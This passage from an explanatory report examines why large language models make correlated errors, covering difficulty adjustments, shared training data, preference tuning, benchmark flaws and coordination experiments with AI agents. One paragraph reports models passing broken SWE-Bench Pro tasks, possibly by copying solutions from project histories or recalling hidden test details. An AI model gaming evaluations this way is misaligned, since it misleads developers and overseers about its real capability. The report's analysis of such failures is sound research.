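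Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, make this the basis of the most serious objection to the results above. (Nikhil Garg also co-wrote *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, and Manish Raghavan the two-firm hiring model.) They reanalysed the two leaderboards with item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare students who take tests of varying difficulty. Its simplest version gives each model j an ability, θ_j, and each question i an easiness, d_i, and a sensitivity to ability, a_i. The probability of a right answer is

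Φ(a_iθ_j + d_i)

where Φ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. Jo and colleagues subtracted this probability from each actual result, scored as 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and measured the correlation between what was left over for each pair of models.

The leftover correlations were strongly positive, as in the earlier studies, when they assumed that all questions were equally difficult. Most of the correlation disappeared when they let each question have its own difficulty, and some pairs went from strongly positive to slightly negative. The two models in the example above are no more alike on hard questions than on easy ones, yet their errors still correlate over the whole test. So difficulty could still explain the trend that Goel and colleagues found, although they dismissed it because models were only slightly more similar on harder questions.

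A second experiment by Jo and colleagues shows that the adjustment can hide real similarity, so they do not conclude that the models are independent. When they applied it to OpenAI's models alone, which presumably have much in common, they found almost no leftover correlation. As they added models from other developers, the similarity among the OpenAI models reappeared. Likewise, 40 closely related income-prediction models looked independent until the researchers added other kinds of models.

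The adjustment estimates each question's difficulty from the same models whose similarity it is meant to test, so it classifies a question they all fail as hard. An analyst who had only the importers' ten products would conclude that the month of the rerouting was hard to forecast. Adding a system that tracked the ships by satellite and got the month right would show that the ten products shared a blind spot.

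Fitting difficulty in this way also pushes the average leftover correlation towards a fixed value. The leftovers for each question must roughly sum to zero across the models, so if some models did better than predicted, others must have done worse. If the sum is exactly zero and all m models' leftovers have the same variance, the average correlation is −1/(m − 1), or −0.043 for 24 models, whether or not the models are independent. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) fitted a model of this type to 24 LLMs, and the average was −0.04. An average near zero therefore results largely from the method. The pattern across pairs is more informative, since some pairs can still have a high leftover correlation.

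### Why a flexible null model always succeeds

Jo and colleagues prove that for any set of models, however alike, some null model makes them look independent. With m models, each question produces one of 2^m possible patterns of right and wrong answers, or 512 for nine models. The null model can treat this pattern as the question's hidden property and give each property the same frequency as its pattern in the data. Once the property is known, whether each model answers correctly is fixed, and fixed outcomes are independent of one another. The null model therefore reproduces the data exactly and leaves no correlation to explain.

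Nine copies of one model would pass this test, because the null model would fit their answers with two types of question, trivial ones that all nine get right and impossible ones that all nine get wrong.

No analyst would deliberately choose such an extreme null model, but less extreme ones also reduce the measured correlation. When Jo and colleagues gave each AI model several abilities instead of one, the leftover correlations shrank towards zero as they added more abilities. The data can't determine how many to include, so the analyst has to decide in advance which causes of agreement to control for, such as general ability or difficulty, and which to treat as part of the problem under study.

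With two abilities per model, the Hugging Face models formed two clusters, which tended to match the models' makers and families. The clusters did not match subjects such as mathematics or reading, which might have been an innocent explanation. Jo and colleagues conclude that these models share something beyond difficulty. The HELM models differed only in general accuracy, so the question remains open for them.

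### Two adjustments with opposite results

Kohli also adjusted for difficulty and found that it explained little of the gap between the real panel and independent voting. Kohli sorted the items into three groups by how much the human annotators had disagreed, and the simulated judges voted independently within each group. On the first dataset, shared difficulty accounted for 6.8% of the gap with three groups and 13.5% with ten. Across all the datasets, at least 66% of the gap remained unexplained.

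Kohli bases difficulty on human responses and sorts items into a few broad groups, while Jo and colleagues estimate it separately for each question from the models' responses. If a question is easy for people but all the models fail on it, Kohli counts the failure as a shared error, whereas Jo and colleagues attribute it to the question's difficulty. Such questions are fairly common. Of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, 15 were outside the third on which people disagreed most. Difficulty also varies within Kohli's broad groups, and the method attributes the effects of that variation to the judges.

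Kohli's figures are compatible with either account. Suppose every judge has the same chance of getting a given item wrong, the nine judges err independently given that chance, and the chance varies between items according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve over probabilities from 0 to 1. If the curve matches Kohli's average error rate of 32.5% and correlation of 0.391, all nine judges will be right on 28.8% of items and all wrong on 4.7%, and the majority will be right on about 71%. The observed figures were 29.0%, 5.1% and 72.0%. Counting how many judges fail on each item therefore cannot distinguish shared blind spots from items that are hard for everyone.

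Human labels help estimate how much of this correlation comes from ambiguous items. Kohli estimated that ten annotators, with labels drawn at random from the 100 for each item, would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. These labels share only the item, so its ambiguity is the only possible source of correlation between them. That correlation is between 0.08 and 0.16, depending on the dataset, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for the LLMs. Ambiguity that affects people would therefore explain roughly a fifth to a half of the LLMs' correlation. The rest could still come from difficulty, but only difficulty specific to LLMs, which for most purposes is the same as a shared blind spot.

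### When difficulty still matters

Why models fail together makes no immediate difference to someone who relies on them as a group. Kohli's panel gives the wrong answer on 28% of items whether the cause is a common base model or the items themselves. The unadjusted correlation is therefore the right one for calculating the error of an average or the value of adding another vote.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* reports that different models' errors had a correlation of 0.83 across questions, or 0.60 to 0.69 by measures that limit the effect of extreme values and remove a common trend with the size of the answer. A test for dependence given the question would not have detected this, because when one model answered a question repeatedly, its answers scattered independently around its average for that question, with leftover correlations between −0.01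 and 0.03. The shared error was in the averages, so taking more samples or adding more of these models would leave much of it in place.

The adjusted correlation is useful for deciding whether to replace some of the models. If every available system fails on the same questions, replacing one with another will not help. If people, a measuring device or a different kind of model can answer those questions, the difficulty is specific to this group of models, and adding such a source could reduce it. The models are therefore best compared with the alternatives that the user could adopt.

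An event that nobody could have foreseen adds to every forecaster's error, so zero is too low a baseline even for forecasters with nothing in common. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* compares an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among people who forecast as part of a crowd. The human correlations are a better baseline than zero, provided the people faced equally unpredictable questions. When the researchers excluded questions whose answers the models might have seen in training, the models' average was 0.78.

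### What a sound measurement reports

Published correlations are hard to compare because each study has its own idea of what independent models would do.

| Study | Newest models tested | What independent models would do |
|---|---|---|
| *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* | 2024 | Choose among wrong options at random |
| Goel and colleagues | 2024, open models only | Agree as often as their accuracies imply |
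| Kohli | 2025 | Vote independently on items that divide people to a similar degree |
| Jo and colleagues | Those on the same leaderboards | Err independently once each question has its own difficulty |
| Tieman and Markou | 2026 | Err evenly across questions but favour the same wrong options as other models |
| Li and colleagues | 2026 | Have an error correlation of zero |

A report on a particular group of models should start with the unadjusted correlation between their errors, since that determines the user's risk. Along with the average, it should give the correlation for each pair, which ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 in Kohli's panel, and the number of models that were wrong together on each question, which the average does not show.

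The report should then give the correlation under at least two null models, as Jo and colleagues recommend. One should estimate question difficulty from results outside the group, such as those of people or very different systems. If the two correlations differ, the report should identify the questions responsible and who, if anyone, gets them right. It should also give the exact model versions, the source of the answer key, how many of its entries someone checked, and a margin of error for the choice of questions. No such margin covers the choice of models, so the measurement has to be repeated when a product changes its base model.

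The measured correlation depends on the questions as much as on the statistic used. Most of these figures come from multiple-choice tests and judgements about short texts, so an importer has no reason to assume that errors in forecasting shipping times correlate to the same degree. The ten importers could measure the correlation between their own errors by comparing a few hundred past forecasts with the actual arrival dates. The sample would need to include months when routes changed, because ordinary months alone would not have revealed the risk of the eight-day error.

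## Tracing the shared errors to their source

The importers could stop using a bulletin immediately and replace a forecasting product within months, but they cannot change the public text that every developer trains on. They therefore need to know which shared layer produces a measured correlation before they act on it. Systems can share training data, base weights, the preferences they are tuned on, the benchmarks that guide their development, and the documents they read while answering. They can also take in one another's outputs.

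Systems that share a layer may make the same errors without that layer being the cause. Two products from one company usually have the same base weights, tuning data and engineers, so a high correlation between their errors doesn't show which of these matters. To show that a layer causes the errors, someone has to change it, hold the others fixed and measure again. A developer could train all four combinations of two base models and two sets of tuning data. If models with the same base but different tuning fail together more often than models that share neither, the base is a cause. The same comparison works for models that share only their tuning. Most of the evidence doesn't meet this standard, and some of it falls far short.

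### Training data

A memory test gives direct evidence that rival companies train on the same text. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the test, which used a benchmark of 500 programming tasks from public software projects. GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over 15 turns to find out what they remembered of each task. Each model reproduced the original programmer's fix, or exact details of the problem, for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's identification number.

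This proves common exposure, but models that had seen a problem were more likely to solve it. Shared exposure can still raise their error correlation, because models that remember the same tasks succeed together on those and fail together on the rest, much as they do when questions differ in difficulty.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* compares models' errors instead. On 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the errors of GPT-4o and Claude had a correlation of 0.82, those of GPT-4o and Gemini 0.75, and those of Claude and Gemini 0.74. All three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

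Some of that correlation comes from events that nobody could have predicted. The site's human crowd had an average squared error of 0.084, compared with 0.16 to 0.18 for the models. If we treat the crowd's error as the unpredictable part, it alone would produce a correlation of about 0.5 between the models' errors. The rest of their errors would also correlate at about 0.5, so the models seem to share avoidable mistakes. This calculation from the published scores is rough because the crowd was not a perfect forecaster and may have had newer information than the models.

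The paper argues that the models inherited these mistakes from human writing. It compares the models' average bias in each of five topics with that of human forecasters before ChatGPT existed, and finds a correlation of 0.87. On technology questions, both groups overestimated by 25 percentage points. But five topics is a very small sample, and the earlier period had only 16 technology questions. If several of those had surprising outcomes, people and models would show the same apparent bias even if neither had learned it from the other. Nobody trained a model on different text to see whether the bias went away.

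*Picking on the Same Person* varied the training data and found that sharing training data reliably made outcomes more alike, so it is better evidence of cause. However, its systems were much simpler than today's LLMs.

### Base weights and preference tuning

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, studied AI agents that bet against one another. Traders in a prediction market buy shares that pay out if an answer is right, so the price of a share acts as the group's estimate of the probability. In this market, a formula set the price of answer A from the number of shares traders had bought in each answer, q_A and q_B:

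price of A = exp(q_A/100) / [exp(q_A/100) + exp(q_B/100)]

With no shares sold, each answer costs 0.50. After traders buy 50 shares of A, its price is 0.62.

Ten agents, all running on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, traded in random order over three rounds. Each agent saw the current price, chose an answer and stated its confidence. It bought shares only if its confidence was above the price, and the larger the difference, the more of its money it spent. Agents began with $100 and kept their gains and losses over 50 questions, so accurate agents gained influence. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and each had one right and one wrong answer.

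The market chose the right answer 67.6% of the time, with a margin of error of 5.2 percentage points, and a single agent did so 70.2% of the time, with a margin of 1.7 points. Given these margins, the market may not have been worse than one agent, but there is no sign that it was better. Markets with 5 to 40 agents all scored between 66.0% and 69.6%.

Begin and colleagues also ran agents separately, using four small models from different developers. Pairs of agents on the same model had an average error correlation of 0.679, which makes ten such agents equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Pairs on different models averaged 0.396, which makes ten agents equivalent to about 2.2. Llama agents had a correlation of 0.66 in a ten-agent market, where they could see the price, and between 0.59 and 0.65 in separate runs, so copying explains little of their similarity.

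Two agents on the same model share its training data, base weights and tuning, so the gap between 0.679 and 0.396 doesn't measure the effect of the base weights alone. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* also found more agreement among models that shared a developer or architecture, but it compared finished models, so it doesn't separate these causes either.

For preference tuning, Begin and colleagues came much closer to changing one layer at a time. Developers usually train a base model on example answers first. Many then use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of answers where a person or another AI preferred one. DPO makes the preferred answer more likely while keeping the model close to its earlier version. Some research groups, including the Allen Institute for AI with its Tulu 3 models and a group at Princeton, publish their models from both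 before and after this step. The effective vote counts below are calculated with the usual formula.

| Model | Error correlation before and after DPO | Accuracy before and after | Effective votes of ten copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.56 → 0.80 | 64.4% → 66.7% | 1.7 → 1.2 |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.47 → 0.75 | 67.9% → 78.1% | 1.9 → 1.3 |
| Princeton, 8 billion parameters | 0.18 → 0.64 | 54.3% → 58.8% | 3.8 → 1.5 |

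The Princeton result is the weakest, because before DPO that model was barely better than guessing, and guesses don't correlate. But the correlation rose sharply in all three cases. Begin and colleagues also considered whether the errors correlated because the models chose their words with too little randomness. Raising the randomness setting of the ordinary Llama model from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54, but ten agents were still equivalent to only 1.7 independent forecasters.

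These experiments show that preference tuning makes copies of a model fail together, which is less than the paper's title suggests. Suppose a model has some chance p_i of getting question i wrong, and its copies answer independently. The correlation between two copies is then

ρ = (variance of p_i across questions) / [average p_i × (1 − average p_i)]

The correlation between copies of a model reaches 1 when the model is always right on some questions and always wrong on the others. A higher correlation between copies therefore means that the model has become more consistent, not that models from two companies have become more alike. Testing that would require comparing the correlation between two model families before and after tuning, and the paper reports cross-family correlations only for finished models. Tuning could plausibly make models from different companies more alike if the companies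 use similar preference data or the same AI judge, but the paper doesn't test this.

Copies whose errors are more correlated can still make a better group if each copy is more accurate. One way to score ten copies is to square the share that are wrong on each question and average over the questions, so a lower score is better. With average error rate e and error correlation ρ, the score equals e² + e(1 − e)[ρ + (1 − ρ)/10]. For the smaller Tulu model, DPO raises the score from 0.265 to 0.293, so the group gets worse even though each copy gets slightly more accurate. For the larger model, DPO lowers the score from 0.216 to 0.180 because the gain in accuracy outweighs the increase in correlation. Removing preference tuning from the larger model just to make its copies less correlated would therefore make the group worse.

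The models in these experiments had at most 70 billion parameters, and the questions were chosen to elicit common misconceptions. The size of the effect and the balance between accuracy and independence may therefore not carry over to the largest models of late 2026.

### Similarity in how models write

A buyer can't retrain commercial products, but can compare their text. Tieman and Markou tested whether models that write alike also fail alike. They collected about 190,000 answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured similarity with a file compressor, which saves space by finding repeated patterns. If C(x) is the compressed size of text x, and C(xy) that of both texts together, the distance between them is

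[C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

If two texts compress to 400 bytes each and 700 bytes together, the distance between them is 0.75. The distance between a text and its exact copy is near zero. Tieman and Markou then shuffled the bytes of each answer and measured the distances again. They subtracted the similarity predicted from the shuffled versions, which removed the part that comes from using the same characters about equally often and kept the part that depends on order. They call the result inferred generative-process diversity, an estimate of how differently two models produce text.

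Greater diversity was associated with fewer shared wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, after adjusting for the models' capability and for how similar their answers were in meaning. The average rank correlation was −0.216, with a 95% interval from −0.309 to −0.122. This modest relationship accounts for about 5% of the remaining variation in the rankings, and the individual intervals for six of the ten benchmarks included zero.

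The result also depends on the adjustments. When Tieman and Markou did not remove the effect of character frequencies, greater distance went with slightly *more* shared failure. Before the adjustment for meaning, the correlation was −0.148 when they controlled for the ranks of the models' capabilities, but only −0.026 when they used a linear adjustment for capability. They give reasons for preferring ranks, but the method is not yet a finished test for safe pairs of models.

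Tieman and Markou argue that developers' names are a poor guide to joint failure, citing earlier findings that models from different companies often choose the same wrong answer. However, they did not test whether this measure predicts joint failure better than names do, and that comparison is still needed. The measure also cannot identify which layer is responsible, because base weights, tuning, instructions and randomness settings all affect how a model writes. It is best used to find pairs of models whose errors deserve a closer look.

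### Benchmarks as a public signal to developers

Developers all use the same popular benchmarks to choose between versions of a model, so a flaw in one benchmark can affect many products even if their developers never share data or weights.

Suppose a model's score is the sum of its real skill and a benchmark-specific part, such as an ability to guess the expected answers on a badly written test. If the two parts are independent and normally distributed, the benchmark-specific part's average share of the winner's lead equals its share of the variance in scores. When real skill has a standard deviation of 10 points across candidate models and the benchmark-specific part has one of 3, the benchmark-specific part accounts for 8% of the lead. If the standard deviation of real skill shrinks to 2 points, that share rises to 69%, even though the benchmark-specific part varies no more than before.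 A developer who keeps choosing the highest-scoring model will then mostly be selecting for the ability to exploit the benchmark's flaws.

SWE-bench Verified tests models on real software problems and checks their solutions with hidden tests. Developers routinely reported the score when they released a model. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious problems in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a particular function name that the task description didn't specify, and others checked for features it didn't mention.

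Those 82 or so flawed tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, so a model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score about 84%. The best score had reached 80.9%, after rising only six points in six months, which left little to gain except by passing tests that reject correct work. Remembering the original fixes helps a model pass those tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case it recalled in its written reasoning a parameter that the hidden tests required but the task did not clearly request. The shared training data thus compounded the benchmark's flaws, because models that had seen the original fixes could pass tests that a capable model that hadn't seen them would fail.

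OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed", although Epoch AI had earlier estimated that only 5% to 10% of its tasks had errors. In a review for Epoch AI, Brand and Denain called it one of the best public tests of coding agents but noted that it covers mainly simple bug fixes in familiar projects. The benchmark also leaves out much of what makes code acceptable. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluator METR asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review solutions that had passed the tests, and found that many would not be merged. Developers who all select for passing these tests could neglect the same qualities.

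The replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, had similar problems. OpenAI recommended this harder benchmark, which has 731 public tasks. Other developers were also moving to it, and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) switched its public dashboard, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The top score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* separately audited the whole set and judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

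OpenAI's lower count was 200 broken tasks, which leaves 531 sound ones. The top model scored 80.3%, or 587 tasks, so it must have passed at least 56 broken ones. The review behind that count found only about 30 tasks with tests that were too lenient, so the model must have passed at least 26 with other defects, such as tests that demanded unstated details. It may have guessed well or remembered the answers. It may also have cheated. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

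This evidence shows that many developers followed a flawed public signal, but not yet that following it made their products fail together. To test that, two developers could each train many versions of a model, choose one version by its score on the popular benchmark and another by its score on the developer's own private test, and then compare the chosen models' errors on new tasks. If the two models chosen by the benchmark shared more errors than the two chosen by private tests, the benchmark would be a cause of the shared errors.

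### Documents read at run time

Documents are the easiest layer to test, because an analyst can change what a product reads without changing the product. In Ezaki and colleagues' road experiment, adding one sentence to the shared message sent nearly all the agents the same way. Only the message had changed, so it must have caused the shift, although the agents' common model may explain why they reacted alike. There is much less direct evidence that retrieved documents cause common *factual* errors.

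People can also blame a visible shared document for more of the shared error than it causes. The importers weight the bulletin at one fifth and their products' readings at four fifths. With a bulletin error variance of 16, the bulletin adds 0.2² × 16, or 0.64, to the variance of their shared error. The base model's typical error of eight days adds 0.8² × 64, or about 41. The forecasts' errors have a correlation of 0.94. If the importers stopped using the bulletin, the correlation would still be 0.94, but their typical error would rise from 6.6 to 8.2 days.

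### When AI outputs reach people

A shared error can spread further if people adopt it and pass it on. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* looked for this in 179 Metaculus questions open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. It compared the crowd's last forecast before that month with its first after February 1, 2023. The crowd had moved towards the forecasts the LLMs later gave, with a correlation of 0.20.

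However, people and LLMs could both have been moving towards the truth. Once the analysis accounted for each question's outcome, the crowd had moved only an extra 2.3% of the distance towards the LLMs' forecasts (95% interval −2.7% to 7.3%). The paper therefore found no detectable transfer of the models' bias to human forecasts. It could have missed a small one, since it had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size observed. It suggests that about 500 questions would allow a reliable test, but its own standard error implies about 1,300.

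The timing also limits the result, because the second forecast could come just over two months after ChatGPT appeared, while the LLM forecasts came from much later models. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, and the crowd forecast is a median, so a few people copying an AI would hardly change it.

The pattern of human bias across topics also showed no sign of transfer. Its correlation with the LLMs' pattern fell from 0.87 before ChatGPT to −0.28 afterwards, but the later figure is based on 60 questions, and chance could easily have produced the change. A randomized experiment would test for transfer more directly by giving AI forecasts to some people and not to others, then comparing how strongly errors correlate within each group.

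### Retraining on beliefs that AI has shaped

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models what happens when an AI system learns from people who have already learned from it. Each person begins with one private signal about the state of the world. The signals are equally precise and their errors are independent, so the best estimate is the plain average. No further evidence arrives. People repeatedly replace their beliefs with a weighted average of the beliefs they hear from others, until everyone agrees. The *learning gap* is the distance between this consensus and the best estimate.

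The model then adds an AI aggregator, a system that combines people's beliefs and gives the result back to them. In each round,

new AI output = s × old output + (1 − s) × weighted average of current beliefs

new personal belief = (1 − c) × average of beliefs heard + c × AI output

A low s means fast retraining, and c is how much a person relies on the AI. The training weights in the first line determine how much each group's beliefs count in the training data.

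Suppose a majority group is twice as large as a minority, and people are five times as likely to be in contact with someone in their own group as with someone in the other. The majority's evidence should get two thirds of the weight in the consensus. Without AI it gets 76%, because the majority's beliefs circulate within the larger group and count more than once. The table applies the formulas of Acemoglu and colleagues to this case, with s = 0.1 for fast retraining and s = 0.9 for slow retraining.

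| Majority's share of training weight | Reliance on AI (majority, minority) | Majority's final weight, fast retraining | Majority's final weight, slow retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 20%, 20% | 72% | 69% |
| 67% | 5%, 60% | 79% | 72% |
| 67% | 60%, 5% | 65% | 66% |
| 90% | 20%, 20% | 81% | 86% |

When training weights are proportional and both groups rely on the AI equally, the AI narrows the learning gap whether it is retrained quickly or slowly. But if the minority relies on the AI far more than the majority does, fast retraining widens the gap. The minority adopts the AI's answer, which is based mostly on the majority's beliefs, and the next version is trained on those changed beliefs. Its training data therefore contain less independent evidence, even though they come from as many people as before.

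Slow retraining is safer here because the AI's first output came from people's original signals, and a slow system keeps much of that output. A slow system's result depends mostly on the training weights, which a developer can choose. A fast system's result also depends on who listens to whom and how much each group relies on the AI, which the developer may not know. In their central theorem, Acemoglu and colleagues prove a precise version of this for strongly separated groups. When s is above some threshold, a range of training weights improves learning for every pattern of contact and reliance they consider, but below it essentially no weights do.

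Slow retraining does not correct badly chosen training weights. In the last row, where the majority gets 90% of the training weight, the slow system does worse than the fast one because it preserves a badly weighted starting point. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that when both groups rely on the AI equally, giving the majority more than a certain share of the weight, 80% in this example, always widens the gap. Giving the minority extra weight can help, but when people rely on the AI only a little, it helps only if the groups are moderately separated. If the groups mix freely, the extra weight overcorrects, and if they barely interact, the AI amplifies the minority's beliefs too much.

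The paper also considers separate aggregators for separate topics, each trained on the group with first-hand evidence. In the model, these aggregators always narrow the gap, and replacing them with one general system makes learning worse on at least one topic. Two assumptions favour that result: uninformed people start with a definite belief of zero instead of no opinion, and each specialized system has the most influence on the group that knows its topic.

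The whole gap in this model comes from giving some people's evidence too much weight, and nobody starts with a hidden common error. Products built on one base model already have such an error, so the same feedback among them would add a second problem.

*Model collapse* is a related but different problem that occurs when developers retrain a generative model on the output of its earlier versions. Rare kinds of content gradually disappear, and the model becomes less varied and less accurate. AI text now appears in news articles, scientific papers and Wikipedia, so one company's output can end up in a rival's training data without either company intending it.

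*Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) examines why people might keep using AI while this happens. In its model, pairs of people produce something together and share the benefit equally, and the quality of AI work falls as more people use AI. Someone who uses AI keeps all of the saved effort but splits the loss in quality evenly with their partner. With one set of values from the paper, the average payoff is 2.5 before AI is available. Once it is available, half of the people use it, and the average falls to 2.25.

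Baumann and colleagues assume that quality falls with use, so their result describes the consequences of collapse and isn't evidence that current models are collapsing. To find out whether recycled output causes shared errors, developers could train two different base models on fresh human text, then train both again with some of that text replaced by a third model's output. If the two models' errors became more correlated, and especially if the models began to repeat the third model's known mistakes, the recycled text would be the cause.

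## Testing whether AI agents follow the shared signal

Knowing which layer a group of systems shares does not show how heavily they rely on it. Error correlations are not enough to measure this reliance either, because a correlation as high as the freight traders' 0.8 can come from a coordination motive, a very precise bulletin or a hidden common error.

An experimenter can distinguish these cases by holding the signals fixed, changing the reward for matching, and checking whether the weight the agents give the public signal changes.

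### A test with numbers

Suppose an experimenter asks ten AI agents to forecast the transit time on an invented shipping route. The route is invented because anything the models remembered about a real one would act as another shared signal of unknown precision. Each prompt contains a bulletin that is typically off by four days and private records that are typically off by two. The experimenter includes these figures in the prompt and explains that every agent sees the same bulletin. Each agent loses points for the squared distance between its answer and the true time. In some conditions, it also loses points for the squared distance between its answer and the average of the other nine. Because that average leaves out the agent's own answer, Morris and Shin's formula applies even to a group of ten.

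| Condition | Predicted weight on the bulletin | Answer if the bulletin gives 40 days and the records 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for accuracy only (r = 0) | 0.20 | 32 days |
| Equal rewards for accuracy and matching (r = 0.5) | 0.33 | 33.3 days |
| Mostly a reward for matching (r = 0.75) | 0.50 | 35 days |
| r = 0.75, but each agent reads a different bulletin | 0.20 | 32 days |

The last row tests whether agents respond to the bulletin because it is public. Boun My, Cornand and Dos Santos Ferreira (2021), in *Public information and the concern for coordination*, point out that if both signals are private and their errors are independent, an agent's best guess of the others' answers is the same as its best guess of the state. The reward for matching should then have no effect on its answer. An agent that still gave its bulletin half the weight would be treating bulletins as authoritative,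 whether or not anyone else could see them.

One answer is a noisy measure of the weight an agent puts on the bulletin, so the experimenter needs many rounds with fresh signals. For each answer, the experimenter plots its distance from the agent's records against the bulletin's distance from those records. The slope of the line is the weight on the bulletin. If the base model makes every answer three days too low, the line shifts down by three days but its slope stays the same, so the test separates a constant hidden error from overweighting.

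If an agent's answers also vary randomly by about two days, 100 rounds in each condition give a standard error of about 0.06 for the difference between two weights. That is easily enough to distinguish 0.20 from 0.50, but only just enough to distinguish 0.20 from 0.33. For the latter, 400 rounds would be safer.

### What people do in this game

Experimental economists have run similar tests on people. Baeriswyl and Cornand (2015), in *The Predominant Role of Signal Precision in Experimental Beauty Contests*, put 108 participants, mainly students in Lyon, into groups of six. In each round, participants saw a private and a public signal, estimated the state, and then chose an action. The action earned more the closer it was to both the state and the others' average action. The private signal was always within 10 points of the state, while the public signal was within 5, 10 or 20 points, depending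 on the stage. The coordination motive, or the weight on matching the others, was 0.85 for twelve groups and 0.5 for the other six.

Weights chosen only for accuracy would have averaged 0.91 on the public signal when it was most precise, 0.50 at equal precision and 0.09 when it was least precise. Participants gave the public signal more weight when it was more precise, but they didn't adjust enough. Even in their plain estimates, they gave precise public signals too little weight and imprecise ones too much.

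The reward for matching had the effect Morris and Shin predict. At every level of precision, participants gave the public signal more weight in their actions than in their own estimates, and the groups with the stronger coordination motive gave it more weight than the others. But when the public signal was more precise than the private one, participants gave it less weight than accuracy alone would justify, even in their actions. In that case, the coordination motive partly corrected their tendency to underweight the public signal instead of making them overweight it.

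In most cases the extra weight was also smaller than in Morris and Shin's equilibrium, because people did not carry the guessing about guesses to its limit. If f is the weight on the public signal in an agent's own estimate, an agent that has thought about what weight the others will use should choose

weight = f + r(1 − f) × (weight expected of the others)

An agent at step one just reports its own estimate. An agent at step two assumes the others are at step one, and so on. The table applies this formula to the freight traders, whose average squared error would be 4 without the bulletin.

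| Steps of reasoning | Weight on the bulletin | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 4.3 |
| Unlimited | 0.50 | 5.0 |

Most behaviour in the experiment fitted one to four steps of reasoning. If the traders reasoned up to three steps, they would still be better off with the bulletin than without it, so shallow reasoning protects the group. According to Baeriswyl and Cornand, an earlier experiment by Cornand and Heinemann led to the conclusion that public information could not do harm, because people reasoned only about two steps ahead.

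Baeriswyl and Cornand object that this calculation assumes a correct initial estimate, whereas people overrate imprecise public signals from the start. If the traders' own estimates gave the bulletin a weight of 0.35 instead of 0.20, two steps of reasoning would raise the weight to 0.52. Their average squared error would then be 5.3, worse than in the full equilibrium. An experimenter therefore needs both an agent's estimate and its action, preferably from separate conversations so that neither influences the other.

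A reward for matching can also have the opposite effect. In Szkup and Trevino (2025), *Biases in Information Choice and its Use*, 466 students played a two-person version in which most could pay for a more precise private signal. When the public signal was very precise, students who worked alone used their information almost correctly. Students whose earnings also depended on matching a partner gave their private signals too much weight, even at a mild coordination motive of 0.25. The bias was especially strong among those who had bought more precise signals than the theory recommends. It persisted when students knew their partner was a computer that would play optimally, but shrank sharply when the experimenters gave them the best statistical guess of their partner's private signal. The difficulty therefore seems to be working out what someone else knows, and LLMs may be better or worse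 at this than people.

Both experiments fixed the coordination motive in advance, but investors can partly choose theirs, for example by holding a share for a week or for ten years. Boun My and colleagues let participants choose how much of their reward would depend on matching. In theory, everyone should choose to be rewarded only for matching, because agreeing on a number that everyone can see is easier than estimating an unknown state. Most participants favoured matching, except when their private information was much more precise than the public signal. An AI trading agent that can set its own holding period faces a similar choice, so its developer may not have chosen its r.

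### How LLMs respond to a reward for matching

As of December 2026, no study seems to have fitted Morris and Shin's model to LLM agents. Each of the available experiments tests part of it.

The experiment by Ballestero and colleagues varies the reward most cleanly. The table shows how often pairs of subjects, including pairs of different LLMs, gave the same answer when asked to name something such as a city.

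| Pair | Any valid answer earns the reward | Matching earns it | Differing earns it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 3.5% |
| Two copies of one LLM | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different LLMs | 37% | 53% | 9% |

The reward for matching raised agreement by 17 percentage points among people, 14 among copies of the same LLM and 16 among different LLMs. LLMs therefore respond to the reward about as much as people do, whether or not their partner is a copy. They agree more often than people mainly because their answers are more similar to begin with.

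The LLMs sometimes switched from their usual answer to one that other agents were likely to choose. When asked for any positive number, they chose 1 in 5.8% of cases, compared with 78.8% when the goal was to match other agents' answers. A beauty contest requires this kind of reasoning about other agents.

The average effect does not reflect how widely the models varied. The reward for matching increased agreement between copies for only 12 of the 16 LLMs. Agreement between copies of Claude 4 Sonnet fell from 89% to 79%, while copies of Gemma 3 27B agreed on 92% or 93% of answers whatever the reward. An analyst who knew only that Gemma agents agreed 92% of the time might infer a strong coordination motive, although the reward had no visible effect on them.

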